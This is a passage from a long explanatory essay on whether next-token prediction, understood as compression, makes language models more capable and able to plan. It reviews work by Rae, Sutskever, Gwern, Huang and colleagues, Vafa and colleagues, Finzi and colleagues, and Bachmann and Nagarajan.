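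Rae's recommendation therefore depends heavily on the choice of corpus. Better compression of the web would be a good target if the web contained useful knowledge in roughly the right proportions, but nobody has shown that it does. Developers clearly don't assume so, because they filter their training text and weight some sources more than others.

Ranking models by description length can also give a different order than their users would. The Chinchilla formula predicts that Chinchilla would have reached a final loss of 2.02 nats if it had trained only on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, slightly worse than Gopher's 1.99. Gopher is therefore the better compressor of that text. Chinchilla became the better model by training on more text, and code lengths for different amounts of text can't be compared directly. For a fixed corpus and a single pass, minimizing description length favors the largest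 network anyone can train, however expensive it is to run afterwards.

The prequential code length depends on every stage of training, as *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* emphasizes, whereas a user has only the finished model. Two runs can end with equally good models even though one learned more slowly and produced a longer code. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, toward the end of a run. That improves the finished model, but the schedule that minimizes total code length might well be different. Post-training, which can determine whether a chatbot is pleasant or even usable, comes after pretraining and does not affect the code length.

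Better compression may still tend to bring more ability, but this has to be tested, because the mathematics alone doesn't establish it. Researchers have often cited the talk as support for the link. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024), for example, cites Rae, along with Delétang and colleagues, for the claim that compression and generalization are closely related. But a year after the talk, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* still described the empirical evidence on compression and intelligence as limited.

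### Data that nobody has collected

In his abstract, Rae also said he would discuss "persistent limitations" on the path to optimal compression. Even a perfect compressor can use only the data it receives, so if no text records whether a new alloy cracks under load, someone has to test the alloy.

This is Li's main objection to equating compression with intelligence, although he is criticizing Sutskever's version of the idea. He accepts equating the two for inductive inference, which means drawing general conclusions from data already in hand. But he thinks compression alone does not account for exploring the physical world or for mathematical and logical reasoning, and does not explain what would drive a system to explore. He considers it far-fetched to answer that a system might run experiments to predict the next token better.

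Hutter, who founded the compression prize, has a theory of general intelligence that supports Li on this point. His idealized agent, AIXI, uses Solomonoff's predictor to forecast its observations and rewards, then selects the action with the highest expected total reward. Ideal prediction is thus one component of the agent, alongside a reward and a rule for choosing actions.

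## Does compressing text better make a model more capable?

A model can learn only from its data, but compressing those data better might still make it more capable. One argument for this starts with what a model still has to learn after grammar and common facts. In another, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, tried to show mathematically that compressing a large dataset well helps with any task that shares patterns with that dataset.

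### The last page of a detective novel

In an interview with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sutskever described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters (transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces the name of the criminal, which the model has to predict. Grammar is enough to predict that a name comes next, but giving the right name a high probability seems to require working out who did it.

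Sutskever calls text a projection of the world. He argues that to compress text very well, a network has to learn some representation of the process that produced it, including people's motives and situations.

The essayist Gwern had made the argument at greater length in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. He describes roughly what a model learns as its loss falls.

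| Loss, bits per character | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so every byte is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation and plurals |
| Below 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genres, so a few sentences at a time sound human |
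| About 0.7 | Gwern's figure for human readers |

A model eventually learns all it can from each kind of pattern, and must then learn a harder kind to improve further. Near the end of this process, it still makes errors such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or saying that a character is dead ten sentences after describing him as alive. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because eliminating these remaining errors requires most of what we call intelligence.

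This argument is convincing for a model that has reached the lowest possible loss, but less so for models that have not, because they can often lower their loss in easier ways. Suppose the novel has eight suspects, so a model that guesses among them with equal probability needs 3 bits to encode the culprit. If the culprit in such novels is nearly always one of the two characters who seemed least suspicious, a model that has learned this pattern needs little more than 1 bit, without connecting any clues. If the training data include a review that reveals the ending, the model may need almost no bits.

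### How little the decisive tokens weigh

The tokens that take real understanding also make up a tiny share of the average loss. In one of Gwern's examples, Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" needs one extra bit for this 73-character sentence, or 0.014 bits per character. Gwern estimates that errors like the one about the dead character add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. In a novel of 600,000 characters, the 3 bits for the murderer's name come to 0.000005 bits per character.

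*Larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay on LessWrong, turns this into an objection. Most of the abilities people associate with AGI might depend on the last small reduction in loss before it reaches the entropy of text, a difference too small to measure without far larger test sets. The loss could then fall exactly as the scaling laws predict without the model getting much closer to those abilities. Gwern had similar doubts. He wrote that training might require more text than exists, or that the network might keep learning facts and surface patterns indefinitely. He found the argument logically impeccable but was not convinced until he saw GPT-3.

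A small reduction in loss can still greatly improve a model's ability to solve hard problems. Interconnects' *Metaphors for what scaling may solve* notes that the last few tokens a model gets wrong can decide whether it solves a hard problem. Suppose a solution contains 50 decisive tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.95. It then gets all 50 right about 8 percent of the time. If the probability rises to 0.99, it gets all 50 right about 60 percent of the time, although the total loss on the solution falls by only about 3 bits, or 0.003 bits per token in a 1,000-token solution.

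Hard-to-predict tokens affect training more than their small share of the text suggests. Once a model predicts the easy tokens almost with certainty, they have almost no effect on its weights. A badly predicted name has a large effect, however many easy tokens surround it. It is less clear whether enough similar cases occur for those effects to add up. Every novel has a different murderer, so the network benefits only if it learns something that helps it predict many of them.

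GPT-3 gained a great deal from a small improvement in prediction, as Gwern argued. He wrote that it had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he seems to have compared bits with nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was closer to a quarter, which strengthens his point. Still, it is hard to tell from a projected loss what a model will be able to do. Gwern projected the loss of a future GPT-4 but wrote "I don't know" when he asked what new abilities it would bring.

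Two recent works help explain why the loss falls so gradually. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), a blog post, attributes scaling laws to the data, which contain ever rarer features whose frequencies follow a power law. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how fast the loss falls with more training text from two properties of the text alone: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. If they are right, much of the benefit of more text comes from learning to use longer contexts. That fits Gwern's order, in which models learn to handle spelling first, then pronouns, then plots, but it doesn't show that models handle plots by reasoning about them.

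### Compressing two datasets together

In a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, Sutskever began by saying he found it mysterious that unsupervised learning, which includes next-token prediction, works at all. In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. A model that has fewer degrees of freedom than training examples, and makes few errors on them, is mathematically guaranteed to make few errors on new examples from the same source. Unsupervised learning has no such guarantee, and developers minimize one quantity but care about another.

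His explanation starts with two files, X and Y. X could be a huge collection of unlabeled text, and Y the examples for a task that someone cares about. Let C(X) be the size of X after compression. A good compressor that receives both files together can use patterns from X to shorten Y, so

C(X, Y) ≤ C(X) + C(Y)

The difference between the two sides measures the shared structure that the compressor has found, and a better compressor finds more of it. Sutskever uses "regret" to mean how far an algorithm falls short of the best possible use of X. An algorithm with low regret has gotten nearly all the help that X can give with Y. X may not help at all, for example if it consists of random bits.

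If K(Y) is the Kolmogorov complexity of Y, its conditional form, K(Y | X), is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it can read X for free. The conditional form defines the best possible use of X. No compressor can beat K(Y) by more than the length of its own decompressor, because a program can always consist of that decompressor followed by the compressed file:

K(Y) ≤ C(Y) + length of the decompressor + a constant

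The sentiment neuron illustrates how X can shorten the encoding of Y. Suppose Y is the labels of 10,000 movie reviews, half of them positive, and both sender and receiver have the reviews themselves. Without a model, sending the labels takes 10,000 bits. If both sides also have X, the unlabeled Amazon reviews, they can train the same network on them. The sender then needs 12 bits to identify one of the network's 4,096 units, a few more to set a threshold, and about 3,900 to correct the 7.7 percent of labels that the unit gets wrong. This is about 6,000 bits fewer than sending the labels without a model.

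A network cannot read trillions of tokens every time it makes a prediction, so developers have no direct way to approximate K(Y | X). Sutskever gets around this with a theorem:

K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y | X) + O(log K(X, Y))

The last term grows only with the logarithm of the total, so it is negligible for large files. The shortest program for both files is therefore about as long as the shortest program for X plus the shortest program that obtains Y from X. Compressing both as a single file gives the benefit of the conditional form without computing it. Next-token training compresses all its data as a single file, because the total log-loss is a code length. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post that explains the talk, considers the conditional form unnecessary, since Solomonoff's method already calls for the shortest programs that output everything observed so far.

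### From the shortest program to gradient descent

No procedure can compute K in general, so Sutskever proposes a practical substitute, gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights during training. A network with many layers is a small computer with limited memory and a limited number of steps, and training searches through the programs it can run. Larger networks can run more programs, so he expects them to come closer to the ideal compressor and have less regret.

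This step is weakest on how close a compressor must come to the shortest program. The theorem concerns the shortest program itself, and a nearly shortest one may still do badly on Y. Suppose the training text compresses to 0.45 terabytes, as in the earlier example of a model with 65 billion parameters. A compressor within 0.1 percent of the best possible total could still use 450 megabytes more than necessary. The labels of 10,000 reviews take up little more than one kilobyte, so the compressor could fail to compress them at all and still come that close. As in the detective novel example, a small task hardly affects the total.

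The ideal compressor can also run for an unlimited time, while training and prediction have to finish. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* describes this as the theory's most notable limitation and leaves open whether gradient descent finds simple programs. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues studied this question in networks that first memorize their training examples and then, sometimes much later, suddenly generalize. They measured a network's complexity by how far they could compress it. Complexity rose in all the networks during memorization. With regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions, it fell again as the network generalized. Without regularization, it stayed high and the network never generalized, so at least in these small experiments, gradient descent on the prediction error alone did not find the simple program.

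Another difference is that reordering a dataset can change what a network learns but hardly affects the ideal compressor. According to *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, someone raised this point after the talk.

Sutskever did offer experimental support from iGPT, OpenAI's 2020 model that predicts the next pixel in an image. He thought text was a poor test because anyone can explain GPT's behavior by saying that it learned which words follow which. As with the sentiment neuron, researchers fitted a simple linear classifier to the trained network's internal values. Larger models predicted pixels better, and their internal values also made it easier to classify small photos. On ImageNet, a harder collection, the largest version came close to the best unsupervised methods but did not match them. It had about six billion parameters and used images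 of only 64 by 64 pixels.

These results make the theory more plausible, but one would also expect them if larger networks simply learned more of everything. Sutskever admitted that his account still needed "lots of waving of hands". For instance, it does not explain why a linear classifier can read out what the network has learned.

### Compression rates and benchmark scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* reports the largest direct test of the link. Yuzhen Huang and colleagues took 31 publicly available models, most with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and compared how well they compressed text with their scores on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics.

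For each area, they collected about 100 million characters of related text: web pages, code from GitHub, and mathematics papers. All of it dated from June to October 2023, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They measured compressed length in bits per character, since the models used different tokenizers, and gave every model a context of 1,900 tokens. They tested only base models, because post-training fits a model to conversations and makes it worse at compressing ordinary text.

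Across the three areas combined, average score and bits per character had a correlation of −0.93, negative because models that need fewer bits score higher. A straight line through the results missed the models' scores by about 3 percentage points on average. Within each area the correlation was about −0.95, and the correlations for single benchmarks were close to that.

| Benchmark | Text compressed | Correlation |
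|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Web pages | −0.951 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | Web pages | −0.881 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Web pages | −0.890 |
| MMLU | Textbooks | −0.930 |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | GitHub code | −0.946 |

Models with unusual architectures, such as Mixtral and Jamba, lay close to the same line. About three million characters of text were enough for a reliable estimate, so evaluating a base model by code length takes little compute. Evaluators can also replace the text whenever developers might have trained on it.

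Huang and colleagues describe the linear relationship as a universal principle, which these data cannot establish. Seven of the 31 models come from Meta's first two Llama generations, so the models are not all independent cases, and only 19 are general-purpose models with scores in all three areas. The researchers also think the relationship may not hold for poorly trained models, which score near chance on many benchmarks however well they compress text.

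Huang and colleagues also left out Alibaba's three Qwen models when fitting the mathematics results. Qwen scored higher than its compression rate predicted, and it may have seen the benchmark questions in training. A separate test checked for this using the 20 percent of tokens in each question to which a model gives the lowest probability. If even these tokens get a high probability, the model has probably seen the question before. Qwen's probabilities were suspiciously high on two mathematics benchmarks, which was a good reason to exclude it, though excluding it also made the line fit better. DeepSeek's coding models were consistently above the line too. Huang and colleagues suspected that these had been trained on private data similar to the benchmarks, but they could not check this and kept the models in.

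### Correlation and cause

A correlation of −0.93 across models is good evidence that compression rates predict benchmark scores, but much weaker evidence that lower loss causes higher scores. A developer with more computing power, cleaner data and more experienced engineers will probably train a model that compresses text better and scores higher on benchmarks, even if the higher scores come from some other effect of better training.

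How well compression predicts a model's ability depends on which text is compressed. Huang and colleagues found much weaker correlations when the text did not match the skill, as when they compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or general knowledge with compression of code. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers gave a stronger correlation than either alone. Models therefore seem to gain ability in a subject by learning to predict text about it, and a general ability to compress seems too broad an explanation.

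If Qwen's developers did train it on benchmark questions, it is an example of how scores can also rise without a corresponding improvement in compression. The more important case is post-training, which makes a model worse at compressing web text but usually a much better assistant. Neither case refutes the claim that better prediction during pretraining helps, but both limit what we can infer about a finished product from its loss.

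Researchers can better test whether compression makes a model more capable by changing one thing at a time. They could compare models that have the same loss, or look for a model that predicts its data almost perfectly but lacks an expected ability. They could also make compression the only training objective and see what abilities appear.

### Equal loss, unequal results

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, held the loss fixed. They generated artificial sentences from a random grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained BERT-style Transformers to fill in masked words until the loss was close to that minimum, and tested whether a linear classifier could recover hidden grammatical categories from the networks' internal values.

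| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A, % | Accuracy on task B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training designed to spoil later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table of correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The first two models have the same architecture and almost the same loss, but their accuracy differs by about 7 points. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose internal values are the correct probabilities. It has a perfect loss but the lowest accuracy, so the normally trained network's internal values contain something useful in a more convenient form than its predictions do.

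Liu and colleagues found that models trained in ordinary ways can have almost the same loss but perform differently on later tasks. Larger models did up to 6.9 points better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Accuracy on these tasks also kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

The better networks were in flatter regions of the loss, where a small change to the weights raises the loss only slightly. Liu and colleagues measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, a sum of second derivatives that is smaller where the loss is flatter. The trace was 8.0 for a normally trained network and 19.3 for a spoiled one. They also proved, under some assumptions, that gradient descent drifts toward flat regions even after reaching the lowest loss. Even a perfect model has a loss above zero, so each batch of text still pushes the weights in a slightly different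 direction. These pushes gradually move the weights to where small changes raise the loss least.

The experiment refutes the idea that loss alone determines ability, but it is compatible with a broader version of the compression argument. Weights that tolerate larger errors need fewer digits to describe, so a flat solution can have a shorter total description than a sharp one with the same loss. That would favor the minimum description length principle over log-loss, though flatness only roughly measures how compressible a network is.

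It is unclear how much the result matters in practice for current models. Liu and colleagues used masked training on simplified data, where networks can get close to the lowest possible loss. Real language models are much further from that minimum, and differences in loss between them may matter more than differences in flatness. However, Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study on more realistic data, in which a deep, narrow Transformer did better than a shallow, wide one with the same loss.

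### Orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, and Newton later explained why. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a next-token model would make the same progress. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws, wrote the positions of the planets and the sun as sequences of tokens, and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

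The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had worked out this law from the orbits should need few examples. Instead, its predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predicted forces, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. For one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which has no physical meaning and does not even depend on distance. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a comparison model, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

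The model predicted well without the expected understanding, but the test may be harsher than it looks. The simulated planets do not pull on one another, and a planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the sequence of positions contains little information about that mass. The model needs the mass to predict the force, but only the comparison model received it directly.

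The model also may not have compressed the orbits as far as possible, even with an R² above 0.9999. That score allows a typical error of up to 1 percent of the spread in positions. If positions vary by about 10 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), the error could be as large as 0.1 units, which is seven times the width of the intervals that the tokens distinguish. The model may still have had a good deal of avoidable loss, which the law of gravity might have helped to remove.

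The board game Othello gives a cleaner test, because the moves so far fully determine the board. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move in 20 million games. About 90 percent or more of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. They then gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the networks on a few examples at a time. A network that represents the board should treat two games alike if they lead to the same board, and should usually be able to tell them apart if they don't.

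The Transformer did badly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained network's 0.708, and 0.624 for telling different boards apart, well below the untrained network's 0.843. Pretraining helped more on a simpler problem, keeping track of a position on a line with five places, where it raised an LSTM's score from 0.456 to 0.782 on the first measure and from 0.718 to 0.921 on the second.

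In Othello, the networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. One might expect this from the objective, because at each position the network only has to predict which moves are legal, and at the next position it can process the whole game again. It therefore has little need to compute every square at every step. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often got some squares wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves.

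These findings weaken Sutskever's claim that accurate prediction leads to a representation of the process behind the data. A model may learn only a partial representation that is enough for the predictions. Text from the web is much more varied than Othello games, and a shortcut that works for one kind of text may fail on another, so training on web text favors general rules more. Experiments are needed to find out how often language models learn such rules, because the loss alone is not enough to determine this.

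### Solving puzzles by compression

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University tested compression without any pretraining. Their program, CompressARC, tries to solve puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which a hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, turns the first grid into the second. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid.

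CompressARC starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, with the answer removed. It minimizes the description length of the whole puzzle, including the bits needed to describe the network and to correct its output. If the network can reproduce the visible grids from a short description, that description probably contains the puzzle's rule, which also determines the missing grid.

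With only 76,000 parameters, CompressARC solved 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles. It took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single gaming graphics card, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a competition that gave the work its third-place paper award. Large pretrained systems now score far higher, but they have learned from vast amounts of text and often from similar puzzles. CompressARC had neither kind of training, and most researchers would have expected a network trained on a single puzzle to solve none.

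This result is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across models, because the training consisted only of minimizing description length. But the result also depended on the network's architecture, which Liao and Gu designed for colored grids. That design contains knowledge about the puzzles that is not reflected in the parameter count.

CompressARC also compresses differently from pretraining. It has only a few small grids to describe, so the size of the network is a large part of the total description length, and the objective strongly favors simple rules. When a model is pretrained on trillions of tokens, prediction errors make up most of the total, so there is much less pressure to keep the network simple. CompressARC therefore supports Rae's point about short descriptions more than the claim that each reduction in a language model's loss makes it more capable.

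### Training as lossy compression

In the theories of Rae and Sutskever, every bit of the text counts equally. In *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), Henry Conklin and colleagues instead treat training as lossy compression, in which a network learns what to discard, and judge a model by whether it keeps the right information.

They use the information bottleneck, an older theory of this trade-off. Let X be the input, Y what the model has to predict, and T the network's internal representation of X. I(X; T) is the number of bits that T contains about the input, and I(T; Y) is the number that it contains about the target. A good representation keeps little of the first and much of the second, so the theory minimizes

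I(X; T) − β × I(T; Y)

where β sets how much a bit about the target is worth. For every amount of information kept about the input, there is a limit to how much of it can be about the target. In "the old ferret, which had eaten, slept", for example, a representation could drop the exact wording of the middle clause and lose little that helps predict the next sentence.

Conklin and colleagues report that many open-weight models approach this limit during training, and that the models closest to it do better on later tasks. This could help explain why Liu and colleagues found that models with the same loss performed differently, since two networks can make the same predictions from representations that keep different information. But the link to later tasks is again a correlation across models, and better training could improve both the representations and the scores.

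### What a learner with limited computation can extract

Finzi and colleagues revise the theory's assumption of unlimited computation, which is the weakest part of Sutskever's argument. Their paper, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), begins with three statements that seem to follow from information theory but conflict with experience in machine learning.

One claim is that no deterministic calculation can create new information. A short program containing the rules of chess can generate a billion games, so the games have almost no more Kolmogorov complexity than the program. Yet a network can learn a great deal about tactics from the games that it could not easily have worked out from the rules.

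In information theory, the order of the data doesn't change how much information they contain. By the chain rule, two large prime numbers and their product take the same total number of bits whether the primes or the product come first. But a learner with limited time can easily predict the product from the primes, while the reverse is very hard.

Training a model to assign high probability to its data can do more than match the data's distribution, because the model can learn structure that the process behind the data does not contain. For example, a program that generates chess games by exhaustive search needs no concept of a pinned piece, but a network without time for such a search may need that concept to predict the program's moves.

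To account for this, Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as the structure in data that a learner with limited computation can extract, and time-bounded entropy as what remains unpredictable to that learner. In the two-part code, both come from the program that gives the shortest total description among those that run within a given time. Epiplexity is the length of that program, and time-bounded entropy is the length of the encoded data. The output of a good random-number generator has a very short description, but a learner without the generator's key can find no structure in it, so its epiplexity is close to zero and its time-bounded entropy is high. A page of passwords is similar, while a page of varied, well-argued prose should have more epiplexity, even if both pages have the same code length.

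This addresses the problem that noise creates for Rae's recommendation. Code length is useful for comparing models on the same text, while epiplexity is meant for choosing, generating or reordering the text. Finzi and colleagues describe ways to estimate epiplexity and report that the estimates differ between data sources and track performance on later tasks. They also used it to find changes to a dataset that improved results on unfamiliar kinds of data. These results are better evidence about cause than a correlation across finished models, because the researchers altered the training data and then observed what the model could do.

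## Can training on one token at a time teach a model to plan?

Planning here means settling a later part of a text before writing an earlier part that depends on it, as a comedian does with a punchline, rather than choosing actions to earn a reward. Critics of next-token prediction often say it rules out planning, for different reasons. Some think a system that writes one token at a time cannot produce a planned text, which the chain rule shows to be false. Others argue that small errors accumulate during generation until any long answer fails. A more serious worry is that teacher forcing may never teach a model to plan.

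### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture he gave at Harvard while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, put the argument about errors in one formula. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, a 200-token answer is correct 82 percent of the time and a 1,000-token answer 37 percent of the time. For a 10,000-token answer, the chance is less than one in 20,000. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In the design he prefers, a model of the world predicts the results of possible actions, and the system searches for the best sequence of actions before it acts. In September 2025, at a New York University seminar, he still described models that generate one token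 after another as doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The formula treats errors as independent and equally likely at every token of every answer. Suppose that half of all prompts are easy and produce no errors, while the other half have an error rate of 2 percent per token, so that the average is 1 percent. The formula uses that average and gives a 200-token answer a 13 percent chance of being correct. The true figure is 51 percent, because every answer to an easy prompt is correct, as are about 2 percent of the answers to the other prompts. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

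The formula also assumes that a model can never recover from an error. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong answer and then correct it. If a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each token and, once wrong, recovers with probability 0.05 at each token, its chance of being on track levels off at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01), or 83 percent, as the text gets longer.

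Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra in LeCun's formula but treats whether its assumptions hold as an empirical question, particularly for systems in which a separate program verifies the output. If an answer has a 13 percent chance of being correct and a program can reliably recognize a correct one, 20 independent attempts produce at least one correct answer 94 percent of the time. The formula is therefore a fair warning about long, unchecked outputs in which every token matters, but it poorly describes models that check their own work or can run a test.

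Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for compounding errors by having small Transformers find paths through a graph. The models could not find the first step, but once given it, they completed even paths of 40 nodes with little loss of accuracy.

### A task that teacher forcing fails to teach

Each graph in the experiment has a central node with several separate paths leading away from it. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start node and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path to the goal. A small example has two paths, 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 and 7 → 5 → 1 → 8. The prompt lists the connections as

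3→9, 5→1, 7→3, 1→8, 9→4, 7→5

and gives 7 as the start and 8 as the goal. The correct answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. A person can solve this easily by working backwards. Only node 1 leads to 8, only node 5 leads to 1, and 5 is connected to the start.

Under teacher forcing, the model can fit most of the answer without doing any of this. When it predicts the 1, its input already contains the true 7 and 5, and the list has only one connection that starts from 5. It can find the 8 from the 1 in the same way. Neither prediction requires knowing the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

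Only the first step, from 7 to 5 rather than 3, takes planning. Once the model has learned the easy tokens, nearly all of the remaining training signal comes from this step, and that signal is hard to use. To predict the 5, the network has to perform a chain of lookups from the goal without writing any of them down. If one lookup is wrong, the chain ends at an arbitrary node and the prediction is no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, the network would have to find the one correct combination out of 10,000, and a nearly correct combination would not lower the loss.

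Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. They also tried two changes. In teacherless training, they replaced the true answer in the input with meaningless tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. In reversed training, they kept teacher forcing but had the model write the path from the goal back to the start. The table shows the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, pretrained on text, got completely right.

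| Paths in the graph | Nodes per path | Random choice of path | Teacher forcing | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary teacher forcing, the model did no better than picking a path at random. A small Transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed in the same way. To check that the models had learned the shortcut, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first step, which was often wrong. On all but the largest graphs, the models then followed the path from that step to its end at least 95 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

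The network is strong enough for the task, since the same network learned it when the answer was reversed to begin at the goal. The shortcut is not the only cause of the failure, though. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, it still did no better than chance. The later tokens therefore don't prevent the model from learning the first one. They could help it, as they do in teacherless training, but the shortcut removes that help.

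The experiment shows that teacher forcing can fail on a task the network is able to learn, but not how often this happens. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. They also list ways around it, such as first training the model on path-finding with the steps written out. Teacher forcing did work for adding three-digit numbers, but a small model learned from fewer examples with teacherless training, and from fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse.

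### Hidden plans in creative tasks

Stories may pose a similar problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine a plot in which Bob turns against his friend Alex and is later revealed to be a double agent who failed on purpose. The writer has to decide on the secret before writing the betrayal. But a model trained to predict the resolution already has the betrayal and Bob's confession in its input, so it can fit the resolution by simple deduction. It may then learn to insert betrayals at random and force explanations onto them afterwards. This is only a conjecture. Real novels are a poor way to test it because judgments of originality are subjective and a model's training data may include almost anything.

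In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore designed small artificial tasks in which they could count original answers. One imitates riddles such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The riddle's writer has to think of "sneakers" first, because it links spies and shoes, even though the word comes last. In the artificial version, the model learns triples of two "children" followed by the "parent" they share, then has to produce new triples.

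The simplest method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. With 100 parents of 50 children each, the model would have to learn 5,000 links. Under teacher forcing, however, the parent is the easiest token to predict, because it is the one node connected to both children in the input. Training therefore does little to make the model choose a parent in advance. Instead, the model learns which second child can follow each first child, which involves 100 × 50 × 49, or 245,000, pairs.

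Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of a model's outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. For Gemma 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, adding the teacherless objective raised this share almost fivefold on the riddle task and on a related task, finding triangles in a memorized graph. The next-token models mostly failed by repeating training examples. In two further tasks, the model had to list connections that form a circle or a line when sorted. Reversing the text makes path-finding easier, but no particular order helps with the triangle, circle or line tasks, so reversal is not a general remedy.

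These failures are milder than the path-finding one because the next-token models did learn the tasks, though inefficiently. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more training data. The teacherless objective also helped much less on real text. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarize news, the objective made summaries slightly more varied for the larger models but not for the smaller ones.

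In *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, an invited talk at the 2026 ICLR conference, Aditi Raghunathan draws a stronger conclusion from this work, calling standard next-token generation "fundamentally myopic". Part of her criticism concerns how models produce variety, usually by picking tokens more randomly, which can make the text less coherent. Raghunathan and her colleagues instead attached a random string to each training example and supplied a new string for each output. The outputs then varied even when the model always picked the most probable token. They don't fully understand why this works, but one of their guesses is that the string lets the model settle on one idea at the start instead of considering every possible idea at each token. According to Raghunathan, a related prefix that steers a model toward different lines of reasoning made repeated attempts at mathematics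 problems four times as efficient.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is the remedy that developers have adopted most widely. The network has k outputs at each position, one for each of the next k tokens, and training averages their losses:

loss = average over positions t of (1/k) × the sum from m = 1 to k of −log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. At the start of the path-finding answer, a second output has to predict the 1 before the input contains the 5, so it can't use the shortcut. After training, developers can ignore the extra outputs and generate text one token at a time.

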